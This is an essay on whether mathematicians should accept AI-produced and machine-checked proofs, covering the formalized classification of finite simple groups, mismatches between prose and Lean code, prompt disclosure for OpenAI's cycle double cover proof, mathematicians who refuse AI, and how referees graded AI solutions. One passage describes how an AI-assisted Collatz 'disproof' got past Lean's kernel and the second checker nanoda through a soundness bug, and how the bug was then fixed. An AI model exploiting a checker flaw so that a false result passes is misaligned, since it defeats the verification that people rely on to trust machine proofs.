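The best precedent for accepting a proof without full human understanding is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing one of these rotations after another gives one of the 24, and every rotation can be undone. Every finite group breaks down into simple ones. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) lists the finite simple groups as 18 infinite families plus 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

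The list of finite simple groups fits on a poster, but the original proof that the list is complete runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Scientific American reported in 2015 that some people put the length closer to 10,000 pages, and that four specialists had just published a 350-page overview. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) described a group of mathematicians who were still only part of the way through rewriting the proof.

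Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a person can go through it and take it in as a whole. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, consider the proof of the classification of finite simple groups well beyond what any single person can survey, and note that mathematicians broadly accept it anyway. Even people who worked on the proof believed it contained many errors, but they were confident that the errors were "fixable", meaning that experts could easily correct them without substantial new mathematics.

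Axiom's formal proof tested that confidence. Over 24 days the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43 million lines of Lean. Most of the errors they found were minor, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that it had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, calls this a key theorem in the classification and says that it is true but its proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the formal version follows the original proof but takes a different route at this point.

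So mathematicians accepted a theorem when nobody had surveyed its proof and the proof relied on at least one faulty argument, and the theorem turned out to be true. This is good evidence for Nguyen, who cites the classification himself. It counts most heavily against any rule requiring one person to be able to explain every step. It is less of a problem for Tao's talk rule, since the specialists who wrote the overview could presumably have given a clear, expert-level talk.

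### Unread and unreadable proofs

Gamburd answers this precedent with the idea of a promissory note, which fits the classification fairly well. People wrote each part for other people to read, and a specialist in one part could explain it to a visitor. Gamburd reserves "article of faith" for a result whose proof is too alien, sprawling or tangled "for any human mind to fathom in a single human life".

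Understanding of the classification of finite simple groups was spread among about a hundred people, whereas there may be AI proofs that nobody understands even in part. The precedent therefore shows that mathematicians have accepted a proof that no single person fully understood, but not that they have accepted one without any human understanding.

But the promissory note was less sound than Gamburd's comparison suggests. Mathematicians presumed that they could produce a correct demonstration of every part, but anyone who had asked for the demonstration of the Unbalanced Group Theorem would have received a faulty argument. Tanswell and Berg mention one possible source of such confidence, the assumption that somebody would have noticed a major error by now. That assumption is reasonable for a well-studied proof, but it is inferred from the fact that nobody has reported such an error.

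Gamburd's distinction is also hard to apply on the day a proof appears. At five pages a day, a mathematician would need a little over eight years to absorb the 15,000 pages of the classification. The written versions of Alpöge's Riemann hypothesis proof, at more than 250,000 pages, would take about 137 years, which makes the proof unreadable by Gamburd's standard of a single life. A hundred people who divided up the pages would need less than a year and a half. Page counts are a crude measure, since one difficult page can take a month and a later author may replace a thousand pages with ten, but the example shows that a community can read a proof that is too long for one person. When a proof first appears, people can know only that nobody has read it, so calling it unreadable is a prediction.

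The promissory-note reply therefore limits the precedent without defeating it. It gives mathematicians reason to be cautious about a proof that many capable people have tried and failed to follow. But when they have good prospects of understanding a checked proof later, the reply doesn't justify rejecting it, and if anything describes how they might accept it in the meantime.

Tanswell and Berg raise a different difficulty, that reliability alone has not been enough to make something a proof. The Miller–Rabin test can establish that a very large number is prime with a probability as close to certainty as anyone likes. The chance of a mistake can be smaller than in an ordinary published proof, yet mathematicians don't regard a successful test as a proper proof. A defender of checked proofs can reply that the primality test leaves a gap between the evidence and the conclusion, however small,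 while a correct formal proof contains every step of the deduction. The remaining doubt is whether the software checked it properly.

### What waiting would cost

If mathematicians had refused to use the classification until one person had mastered the whole proof, they might still be waiting. Refusing to accept a theorem also holds up every result that depends on it, and formal libraries make this easier to see. Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems, and as Hales points out, people can use any of them to prove more. Someone who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a basic fact about lengths and angles, cites it from the library instead of proving it again.

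Companies are now building such libraries on a much larger scale. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes translating a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into about 16 million lines of code. Researchers and AI agents can import its theorems directly into new formal proofs, even if nobody can explain the code behind a theorem or a journal refuses to publish the theorem.

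The Riemann hypothesis shows the strength and limits of the practical argument. Number theorists have long proved theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". Accepting a checked proof of the hypothesis would let them delete the "if" from all of these at once. But they proved those theorems while the hypothesis was still open, so withholding acceptance wouldn't prevent anyone from working out the consequences, though it would leave them conditional. The delay matters more to somebody who needs a definite answer, such as an engineer relying on a bound or a young researcher whose next paper depends on the result.

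In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) believe that a well-run effort to formalize mathematics could enormously expand mathematical discovery, but they are deeply concerned by calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They think a poor effort would waste resources at best, and would more likely do lasting damage. They are all enthusiastic about formal proof, so their warning is hard to dismiss as hostility to machines.

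### When the formal statement is wrong

All these arguments assume that the checked proof establishes the theorem people think it does. A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros is easy to spot, because the statement takes two lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives examples where a wrong statement would be much harder to spot. In one formalization, just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

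The formal classification of finite simple groups is another example. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of all the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib lacks. The Xena post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. According to the post, by far the strongest evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it.

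Checking a proof can expose some errors in its definitions. If a faulty definition left the Monster off the list of finite simple groups, the formal classification theorem would be false, and a sound proof assistant would not accept any proof of it. A definition so loose that it let unwanted groups onto the list would be more dangerous, because the theorem would become weaker and easier to prove, and Lean would still accept a valid proof. Somebody has to read the definitions to rule that out.

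Sometimes the code proves a true and interesting theorem other than the one in the paper's title. Of the 290 papers in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Xena found around 38 whose code did not state the main theorem. One paper announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who heard only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily have assumed it did.

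The prose can also differ from the proof that the machine checked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a faulty proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who checked only that the code compiled would have thought that Lean had confirmed the faulty argument.

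Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches between the text and the code of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. They do not claim that the text is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Their findings therefore do little to weaken the case for accepting checked theorems, but they are a bigger problem for the text version of the explanation requirement, because a readable paper that comes with a checked proof may explain a different argument, or a broken one. Riehl anticipates this by proposing that referees vet both the paper and the proof.

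Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a warning that people must still check that the formal statements match the informal ones. Defenders of unexplained proofs can accept this condition, but checking 5,600 lines of definitions is a substantial job, and somebody has to be willing to do it.

### When the checker is wrong

A correct formal statement doesn't help if the proof assistant accepts a bad proof of it. For example, on July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd.

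De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. Lean gives every expression a type, such as "whole number" or "proof of this statement", and the kernel has to check that the types fit together. Users can define new types, sometimes by nesting one inside another. To handle certain nested definitions, the kernel built a simplified version that left out any parameter the definition didn't really use, and it checked only that version. A user could therefore put an expression of the wrong type in place of an omitted parameter and get the kernel to accept a proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that has no proof. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could prove, in the words of Lean's release note, "any other theorem".

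Ordinary users were unlikely to trigger the bug by accident. The part of Lean that reads their code would have caught the bad expression, so an attacker had to use a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. The episode was more worrying because the proof also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language. Nanoda did inspect the slot that the kernel skipped, but the week-old version that Kumar's proof passed had an unrelated bug, and the bad expression was disguised in a form that this version would accept. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

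On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and the Lean developers pushed a fix an hour later. An OpenAI researcher then used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the kernel. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all of these. Two days before de Moura's account, Paulson (2026) had written in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. The nanoda results partly answer him, but the later bugs came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often a second checker would protect a user who doesn't suspect a bug.

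Lean has become harder to fool since then. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reported that Lean came with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it will never accept a contradiction, provided a standard form of set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so con-leche is not entirely independent of the kernel, and its compiler could still contain bugs. To reduce that risk, the developers made a second version in another language. Breitner (2026), who supervised the AI systems that wrote con-leche, recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used it on the Riemann hypothesis proof. He had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

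Size remains a weakness. De Moura notes that one project already exceeds 50 million lines and that people are proposing libraries of more than a billion, which the current method of using external checkers cannot handle. People are also least likely to be able to explain the largest proofs, so these proofs may have the least protection from either checking or explanation.

An explanation would have been useful in the Collatz case, because an expert who asked for the main idea would soon have become suspicious. To disprove the conjecture, one has to show that some starting number never reaches 1, and the bug gave no reason to believe such a number exists. But Gopinathan exposed the error without an explanation, three days after the disproof appeared. In the classification, by contrast, experts had written out a human argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem and other mathematicians relied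 on it, but it contained a fault that was discovered when a company translated the work into Lean.

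## The case that an explanation is too little

Some critics of the explanation requirement think that even an excellent explanation leaves out something important. Some of them want to know how people and machines arrived at the proof, which a clear paper need not mention. Others want mathematicians to do the mathematics themselves, so a clear account of a machine's work doesn't satisfy them. Critics who find the requirement too strict, by contrast, would let mathematicians use a checked proof before anyone can explain it.

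### Publishing the method as well as the proof

When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, people asked whether it was correct and whether anyone could understand it. The next day, Peter Woit of Columbia University proposed that they also ask exactly how the company had produced the proof. In *A Modest Proposal* (2026), Woit suggests that mathematicians adopt a version of the standard experimental scientists follow. Anyone who uses AI agents would have to publish, along with the proof, "a detailed explanation of how these agents were used". He wanted OpenAI to say which agents and training data it had used, and what prompts it had given the agents and when.

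Experimental scientists describe their methods partly so that others can repeat the experiment. Woit thinks this matters less in mathematics, where readers can check the proof itself. He wants methods described mainly so that other mathematicians can adopt and improve them. Editors could also treat a result that came from typing "solve problem X" differently from one that took original human work, and a dated record would help settle who had priority.

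Woit had heard a rumor that news of Buckmaster and Alpöge's progress on the problem had reached OpenAI. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's proof used a method similar to theirs, but the company's mathematician Sébastien Bubeck denied that their work had influenced it. "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," Bubeck said. Dated prompts would let outsiders test that denial, but wouldn't show what the model had learned in training. Woit expected that gap to make priority hard to settle.

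Boldt, who wants human authors to explain AI results, had asked for similar records a month earlier. He wants authors to publish the exact version of the model, every prompt, and the exact version of any harness (software that guides a model by giving it further prompts, data or tools). The Leiden Declaration asks authors to disclose that they used AI, but they can do so without revealing what they typed. Boldt calls the missing information "deplorable" and fears that prompting will become a secret art, which he compares to sixteenth-century mathematicians hiding their solution to the cubic equation.

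When OpenAI's model settled the unit-distance problem in May 2026, the company released the model's "chain of thought", its written reasoning, but not the prompt. Two months later it published the whole prompt for its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which Boldt cites as an example for others to follow. That proof is short enough that we can compare what readers can learn from the mathematics with what they can learn from the prompt.

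### The cycle double cover proof

A graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). A cycle is a loop of edges that returns to its starting point without visiting any other vertex twice. A bridge is an edge whose removal would disconnect part of the graph, so no cycle can include one. The conjecture was that every graph without a bridge has a list of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice.

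For example, the corners and edges of a cube form a graph, and the outlines of its six faces are six cycles. Each edge lies between two faces, so it belongs to two of these cycles. The same method works for any bridgeless graph that one can draw on paper without crossings, but other graphs don't come with faces to trace. *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) uses a 1987 letter from the graph theorist Bill Tutte to show that the problem is at least 80 years old, though news reports described it as 50 years old.

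OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* is three pages long and begins with two known results. The first is that it is enough to prove the conjecture for graphs in which exactly three edges meet at every vertex. The second, which François Jaeger and P. A. Kilpatrick proved independently in the 1970s, is that one can label the edges of any bridgeless graph with three-bit strings other than 000 so that the labels at each vertex add up to 000. The sum of two strings has a 0 wherever their bits agree and a 1 wherever they differ, so 100 + 010 = 110, and any string added to itself gives 000.

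The next step replaces each label with a pair of strings that differ by that label. Suppose the three edges at a vertex are labelled 100, 010 and 110. Their pairs could be {000, 100}, {100, 110} and {000, 110}. Each string at this vertex then appears exactly twice.

If one can arrange this at every vertex, the rest is easy. The edges whose pairs contain 000 form separate cycles, because each vertex has either two of these edges or none. The same is true for each of the other seven strings. Each edge has two strings in its pair, so it lies in exactly two of the cycles.

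The pair chosen at one end of an edge may not match the pair chosen at the other. Adding the same string to everything at a vertex changes its pairs without breaking the pattern. Finding a string for each vertex that makes both ends of every edge agree amounts to solving a system of linear equations in bits. Such a system has no solution only if some of its equations add up to 0 = 1. OpenAI's proof shows that whenever the unknowns cancel in a combination of the equations, the other side counts certain edges once from each end. That total is even, and even numbers count as 0 in this arithmetic, so the combination gives 0 = 0. The equations therefore have a solution, and the graph has a cycle double cover.

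Other mathematicians soon wrote their own accounts. Geelen (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, rewrote the argument to clarify it for himself and said that he had no new insights to offer. Oum (2026), in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, wrote a version for advanced undergraduates, revised with some help from GPT 5.6. He also listed related open questions, such as whether five groups of cycles always suffice instead of the eight that this proof uses. So by early August the proof had a readable text and people who could explain it, which satisfies both the text version and the waiting version of the requirement. Neither exposition uses the prompt.

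### What the prompt adds

The only information about authorship in OpenAI's paper is a statement that the proof is "entirely due to GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra" and that a related model wrote it up. OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* shows that people did more than type in the conjecture and wait, which a reader might not realize from the paper alone.

The prompt tells the model to assume that a complete proof exists, so whoever wrote it had already decided which answer to look for. It lets the model run up to 64 agents at once. The model should start them on very different approaches and not tell most of them which one currently looks best, so that they don't all converge on the same dead end. If an approach depends on a missing step as hard as the conjecture itself, the model should mark it as blocked until there is a new idea.

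The prompt also assigns agents to attack every candidate proof and lists errors to look for, such as mistaking a closed route that repeats an edge for a cycle, or creating a bridge while simplifying the graph. Boldt thinks that experts who knew the pitfalls of the conjecture must have written the prompt. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American, for *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, that most of it was "scaffolding" to make the model put in enough effort. Sutherland's description fits the instruction to spend at least eight hours before giving up, while Boldt's fits the list of errors, which required knowledge of graph theory to write.

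The prompt doesn't contain the idea of the proof. It doesn't mention Jaeger and Kilpatrick's theorem, pairs of strings or a system of linear equations. The nearest hints are "flow formulations" and "algebraic viewpoints", two of the eleven kinds of work it lists for the agents to try. (Graph theorists call a labeling like the one in the proof a flow.) The prompt supports OpenAI's statement that the model found the argument. It also shows that people chose the problem and steered the search. Readers could not have learned either fact from the mathematics in the three-page proof.

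OpenAI's two documents include no transcripts of the agents' work and no code for the harness, which the prompt calls only "multiagent v2". They don't name the people who wrote the prompt or mention earlier drafts or failed runs. Boldt complains that OpenAI did not reveal the model version. Both documents name GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, so he may have wanted something more exact than a product name.

The unreported failures matter most for judging how much people contributed. Whoever wrote the prompt could have taken its list of errors from the literature or compiled it from earlier failed runs. If OpenAI's staff spent weeks studying bad proofs and revising the instructions, they contributed much more than they would have if the first attempt had succeeded. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the successful run took just under an hour,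 but that figure doesn't include the time people spent preparing for it.

The prompt also leaves open how much the model drew on earlier mathematicians' work. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, quoted in The Decoder, traced the proof's main ideas back at least to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's paper does not cite. Bloom assumed that this work had influenced the proof, because AI systems usually begin by finding and reading papers on the problem. The prompt allowed agents to search for standard theorems but not for a solution to the conjecture. Transcripts might show whether any agent came across the 1983 paper, but the model could also have learned the paper's ideas in training.

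Bloom noticed the debt to earlier mathematicians because he understood the argument and knew the literature, so a good explanation was more useful here than the prompt for giving them credit. The prompt was more useful than any explanation for dividing credit between OpenAI's staff and its model.

### Incomplete and edited records

Some readers of Woit's post thought he was asking too much. One of them, Andrew, pointed out that nobody expects a person's inspiration to be reproducible. A mathematician might fill notebooks for years and then have the key idea while putting the bins out. Another, Michael Bussmann, asked why people should demand more of a language model than of their colleagues. Woit replied that he wanted mathematicians to know how people were using the new tools, so they could decide what to do about them, and that he was not asking for reproducibility.

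Nobody can copy out the moment by the bins, but a company already has its prompts on file and can easily post them. Other people can then use the prompts on different problems, even if the same prompt doesn't produce the same proof twice.

Boldt admits that language models are partly random, so nobody can reproduce a run exactly. He suggests repeating the run several times and comparing the results, as chemists do with reactions that involve some chance. That works only if other people have access to the model and can afford to run it. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used an internal model, and according to Woit the estimated cost was more than $10 million. An outsider with the complete prompt could have learned from the prompt but could not have repeated the experiment.

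The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without pay, also called on companies to release details of how they obtain results. But in the passage that Woit quotes, the group begins by asking them to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. Doing so would remove one of the main obstacles to repeating their work.

A harder problem is that companies choose what to publish. In February 2026 OpenAI released its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research questions that experts had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. OpenAI included an appendix of example prompts that "aim to simulate our manual interactions with the models". These examples may be fair, but they are reconstructions, so readers cannot use them to measure how much the staff helped. Discussing the cycle double cover proof, Bloom raised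 the related concern that companies attack many open problems and report only their successes. A single successful prompt does not show how often similar prompts fail.

The second round of First Proof, in June, offers a better model. According to Boldt, it guaranteed that the AI systems worked without human help, published the prompts and harnesses in full, and had several independent experts grade each answer without knowing where it came from. Companies announcing proofs of famous theorems have so far worked under much looser conditions. Journals could ask them for transcripts and a list of failed runs, but would still have to trust that the records were complete.

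Even a perfect record would not replace an explanation. Someone who read all 64 agents' transcripts might know exactly where each idea first appeared and still not see why the theorem is true. Boldt therefore asks for both. The demand for records adds to the explanation requirement, and counts against it only when people treat a clear paper as evidence of who did the work.

### Mathematicians who work without AI

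Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist who directs the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, welcomed the Leiden Declaration in a comment quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*. He says that mathematical ideas, "like children, must be nurtured and grow over the years". Neither explanations nor records can provide that nurturing. He wouldn't want AI to educate his children, and for the same reason he thinks about his mathematics without it. He also avoids reading AI-generated text as far as he can.

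Like supporters of the requirement, Scholze thinks mathematicians aim at human understanding. He describes only his own habits and does not propose a rule for others, but those habits still pose a problem for the text version of the requirement. An AI-written explanation would satisfy that version, but Scholze would prefer not to read such an explanation, however clear it was.

The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) has turned similar habits into public commitments. It announced its founding in September 2026 and aims to protect mathematics "from the jaws of AI companies". Members promise not to work with commercial AI companies, whether by supplying technical labor, mathematical knowledge, advice or publicity. They also promise not to publish AI-generated mathematical texts, including papers, referee reports and teaching materials.

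The second promise resembles the human-written version of the requirement, except that members apply it to themselves. They may still use AI to look for a proof, as long as they write the paper themselves. The AI-free caucus, a stricter group within the Association, rules this out too. According to the Association's *Members* page, people in the caucus find proofs, explore examples and pose research questions without prompting AI tools. In early October the Association had 808 members, 532 of them in the caucus. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026) gives the numbers as 1,008 and 654 on October 21. About a third of the members had therefore not promised to keep AI out of their research, even though the Association was founded to resist AI companies.

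Vladimir Lazić of Saarland University goes further in *Where I Stand on AI* (2026) and objects to other people's papers, a growing number of which carry human names and some version of the label "AI generated, human verified". He thinks the person behind such a paper, who may not be an expert, asks one AI agent to settle a conjecture, a second to translate the draft into a proof assistant, and a third to write the paper. The person then polishes the text, adds some references and posts it.

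Lazić asks how this differs from the following case. A professor gives a problem to a doctoral student, who struggles for months and writes up a solution. The professor makes cosmetic changes and posts the paper as sole author, with a note that it is "student generated, professor verified".

Unlike the professor, who robs a student, someone who uses a machine's proof has no victim. Lazić expects this reply and thinks it inconsistent, since people who make it also talk about their "conversations with AI". His comparison has force even without a victim, because readers of the professor's paper would still credit the wrong person. However, the label makes the paper less misleading. If the professor said that a student had found the proof, readers would have reason to ask why the student wasn't named, but not to doubt the theorem.

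Many of the papers Lazić describes would already fail the person version of the requirement, because a human who doesn't know the methods can't answer questions about the proof. He disagrees with that version over cases in which an expert gets a proof from a machine, studies it for a month and gives an excellent talk about it. Such an expert would meet the requirement, but Lazić would still deny that they were the author if they had contributed only a prompt. Journals could resolve this dispute over credit by listing such people as expositors, without changing what they demand of the proof.

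### Learning by struggling

Those who refuse to use AI argue that people become mathematicians by spending months trying ideas that fail, which teaches them which methods suit which problems, what a promising approach looks like and what to ask next. Someone who receives the finished proof with a good explanation can follow every step without gaining these abilities. Lazić warns young researchers who rely on AI that their skills "will not develop out of passive learning". The Association for Human Mathematics says that mathematicians acquire expertise "through writing and careful thinking", and that students are losing chances to gain the deep understanding that others expect of them.

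The cycle double cover proof shows some of what an explanation can omit. Bloom imagines earlier mathematicians trying the natural labeling, finding that the linear algebra failed, and giving up because they had expected to fail. A student who reads Geelen's notes sees the version that works, but doesn't learn how the obvious version fails or that a small change was worth trying afterward. People can also learn from a problem they never solve, as Gowers learned about polynomials from his childhood attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem.

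*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a more recent case. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Scott Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working toward a proof for as long as he had known her. On the night of the release, she recognized that the paper used a bizarre new construction in place of the usual ones and noticed that it cited earlier work without saying how it got around known impossibility results. She also suspected that a more natural proof might exist. She found the paper horribly written and needed AI help to read it, but a newcomer probably could not have made those observations in one evening.

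This is one anecdote, and Moshkovitz had also spent those years reading and talking to other experts. Scholze speaks only from experience, and neither Lazić nor the Association cites any research on learning. Their claim is still plausible, because mathematics teachers have long set exercises for the same reason. But exercises also show that people can learn by struggling with problems somebody else has solved, and a teacher can withhold a machine's proof from students as easily as a human's.

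Research is different because mathematicians build careers on new results, and few can spend three years rediscovering a published theorem. Lazić imagines all mathematicians handing their research to AI. They would lose interest in doing it themselves, departments would stop hiring, and in less than ten years nobody could describe the state of the art in any branch of mathematics. He doesn't expect this to happen, because he and others are resisting it. The ten-year figure is a guess, but the scenario exposes a weakness in the explanation requirement, which depends on people who can explain difficult proofs and tell a good explanation from a bad one. If they acquire those abilities by doing research, a community that only received explanations would eventually run short of such people.

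This objection applies most strongly to the text version, because an AI system could supply both the proof and the explanation. The person version requires someone to study the proof closely, though that is less demanding than finding it. Still, rejecting an explained proof wouldn't give anyone the experience of searching for it. Departments can address the problem more directly through what they teach and whom they hire, and the Association has set up working groups on both.

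### Lemmas, theorems and open problems

Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, uses language models heavily and shares many of his colleagues' worries about them. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026), he sees no good reason to let a machine prove "Lemma 3.2" but not "Theorem A". A lemma is a smaller result that mathematicians prove on the way to a main theorem, and one paper's lemma may be as hard as another paper's theorem.

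Idrissi's question is awkward for anyone who lets AI handle the details but reserves the main result for people, though not for the AI-free caucus, whose members use AI for neither. Someone who holds the middle position could answer that a researcher who hands one lemma to AI still gets practice from the rest of the paper, unlike one who hands over everything. That is a reasonable guide for a supervisor, but an editor would find it very hard to turn into a rule about which parts of a proof a machine may supply.

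If an AI system settled a question that had bothered Idrissi for years, he would be glad to know the answer, but he wouldn't consider the work "done" until he understood what made it true. He is happy for a machine to suggest the key idea, provided that the person who signs the paper has checked the argument and can explain it. When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find mistakes and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, since different models may make the same errors. His practice is close to the person version, and it shows that people can take understanding seriously without insisting on finding every proof themselves.

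On October 7, 2026, the day after OpenAI released more than 700 files of AI-generated mathematics, the Association for Human Mathematics addressed more than its members' own conduct. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it complained in its *Statements* (2026). It called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power", denied that the files advanced the subject, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

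Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, replied two days later. Ramanujan, a self-taught mathematician, had once sent pages of new identities to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, and Aaronson imagined Hardy responding by asking who had told Ramanujan to prove them. Aaronson thought anyone should be free to solve open problems, even a hated corporation. He saw no argument that leaving them alone would serve the public and not just mathematicians' careers. He also thought a ban would be unenforceable once anyone with a subscription could use equally capable models.

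Aaronson summarizes the position he rejects as "no one should spoil our fun", which is not quite fair to the Association. The Association appealed to norms that keep mathematics trustworthy and in the public interest, though it didn't explain in its short statement how solving an open problem with AI would violate them. Aaronson's point about enforcement is a strong objection to a ban on companies, but it doesn't apply to people who choose to work without AI. He also wants to keep human understanding at the center of mathematics, and expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers could use them to do many new things.

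Aaronson and the Association therefore both have reason to want explanations of the October proofs. But even an excellent explanation of every proof would not have answered the Association's complaint, because it objected to OpenAI solving the problems at all.

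## Does a clear write-up show that a person contributed?

Editors and hiring committees use papers to judge the people who sign them, as well as to learn new mathematics. Now that an AI system may have written the proof, they need to know whether a clear write-up is still a sign that a person contributed.

One way to find out is to treat the requirement as a test and look for its errors. A false pass is a result that meets the requirement even though no person made the contribution the test is meant to detect, and a false failure is a result that doesn't meet it even though a person did.

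### One theorem with four histories

Imagine that nobody had yet noticed that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n. (It is really a standard exercise, which keeps the mathematics short.) A mathematician called Vera publishes this proof:

> The expression n³ − n equals (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers. One of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3, and at least one is even. So the product is a multiple of both 2 and 3, and hence of 6.

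The paragraph is clear and shows why the theorem is true. It could have come about in four ways:

- Vera spotted the factorization and wrote the paragraph herself.
- Vera spotted the factorization, and an AI system turned her rough notes into the paragraph.
- An AI system found the argument. Vera studied it until she understood it, then wrote the paragraph in her own words.
- An AI system found the argument and wrote the paragraph. Vera typed in the question and signed the answer without studying it.

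| Who found the argument | Who wrote it up | Text version | Human-written version | Person version | Waiting version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | Vera | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Vera | AI | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AI | Vera | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AI | AI | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass, once a reader can explain it |

All four papers contain the same words, so an editor who applies the text version has to treat them alike. If the editor wants to know whether a person found the argument, the text version wrongly passes every paper whose argument the AI system found. The human-written version wrongly passes Vera when she only wrote up a machine's idea, and wrongly fails her when the idea was hers and a machine wrote it up. The person version is wrong only when Vera has studied the machine's argument. The waiting version depends on what readers can explain, so the editor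 learns very little about Vera from it.

These verdicts depend on which contribution the editor is looking for. Readers have traditionally taken a proof as a sign that its author found the argument, so finding the argument is the natural contribution to test for. But choosing a good problem is also a contribution, and an editor who counted it might say that Vera contributed something even when she only typed in the question. The person version would then produce a false failure.

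False failures also happen when people explain their own ideas badly. Suppose Vera spots the factorization but writes only, "Factor the expression. The rest is clear." An editor applying the text version might reject her paper even though she did all the mathematics. If she asked an AI system to expand her note, she would fail the human-written version. Mathematicians who have to publish in a second language face the same choice with much longer papers.

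### What referees thought of machine write-ups

To find real cases where a clear write-up wrongly suggests that a person contributed, we need clear proofs that an AI system is known to have found and written without help. Company announcements rarely provide such proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that when the prompts and interactions behind announced results are unavailable, "human insight may have steered the search to an unknown degree".

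The first round of First Proof, in February 2026, had the same problem, because the organizers let anyone try the questions. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that it was sometimes hard to tell how much the AI systems had done without guidance from mathematicians. The organizers decided to run the next round of tests themselves.

For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. They gave the problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three systems that academic teams had built on commercial models: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, Moonshot from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no further human input.

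The organizers used animal code names, such as Ocelot and Badger, to hide the systems' identities, and 30 experts met at Harvard to review the solutions. Two or three experts read each solution. They gave the most weight to correctness but also commented on the ideas, the writing and the citations. The editors then rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected.

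The editors graded 39 solutions, because server errors left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem. They judged five essentially flawless and 12 in need of minor revisions, and counted both grades as passes. They judged that three needed major revisions and rejected the other 19. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

These grades are a weak measure of clarity because the organizers had told referees not to place a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. The referees' comments are more useful, and in a few of them the referees describe the kind of text that would cause a false pass. They thought the exposition of ChatGPT's solution to a problem in computability theory was "perhaps slightly above average when compared to typical human solutions". One referee called ProofCouncil's solution to a topology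 problem "the closest facsimile to one that might be written by an actual mathematician".

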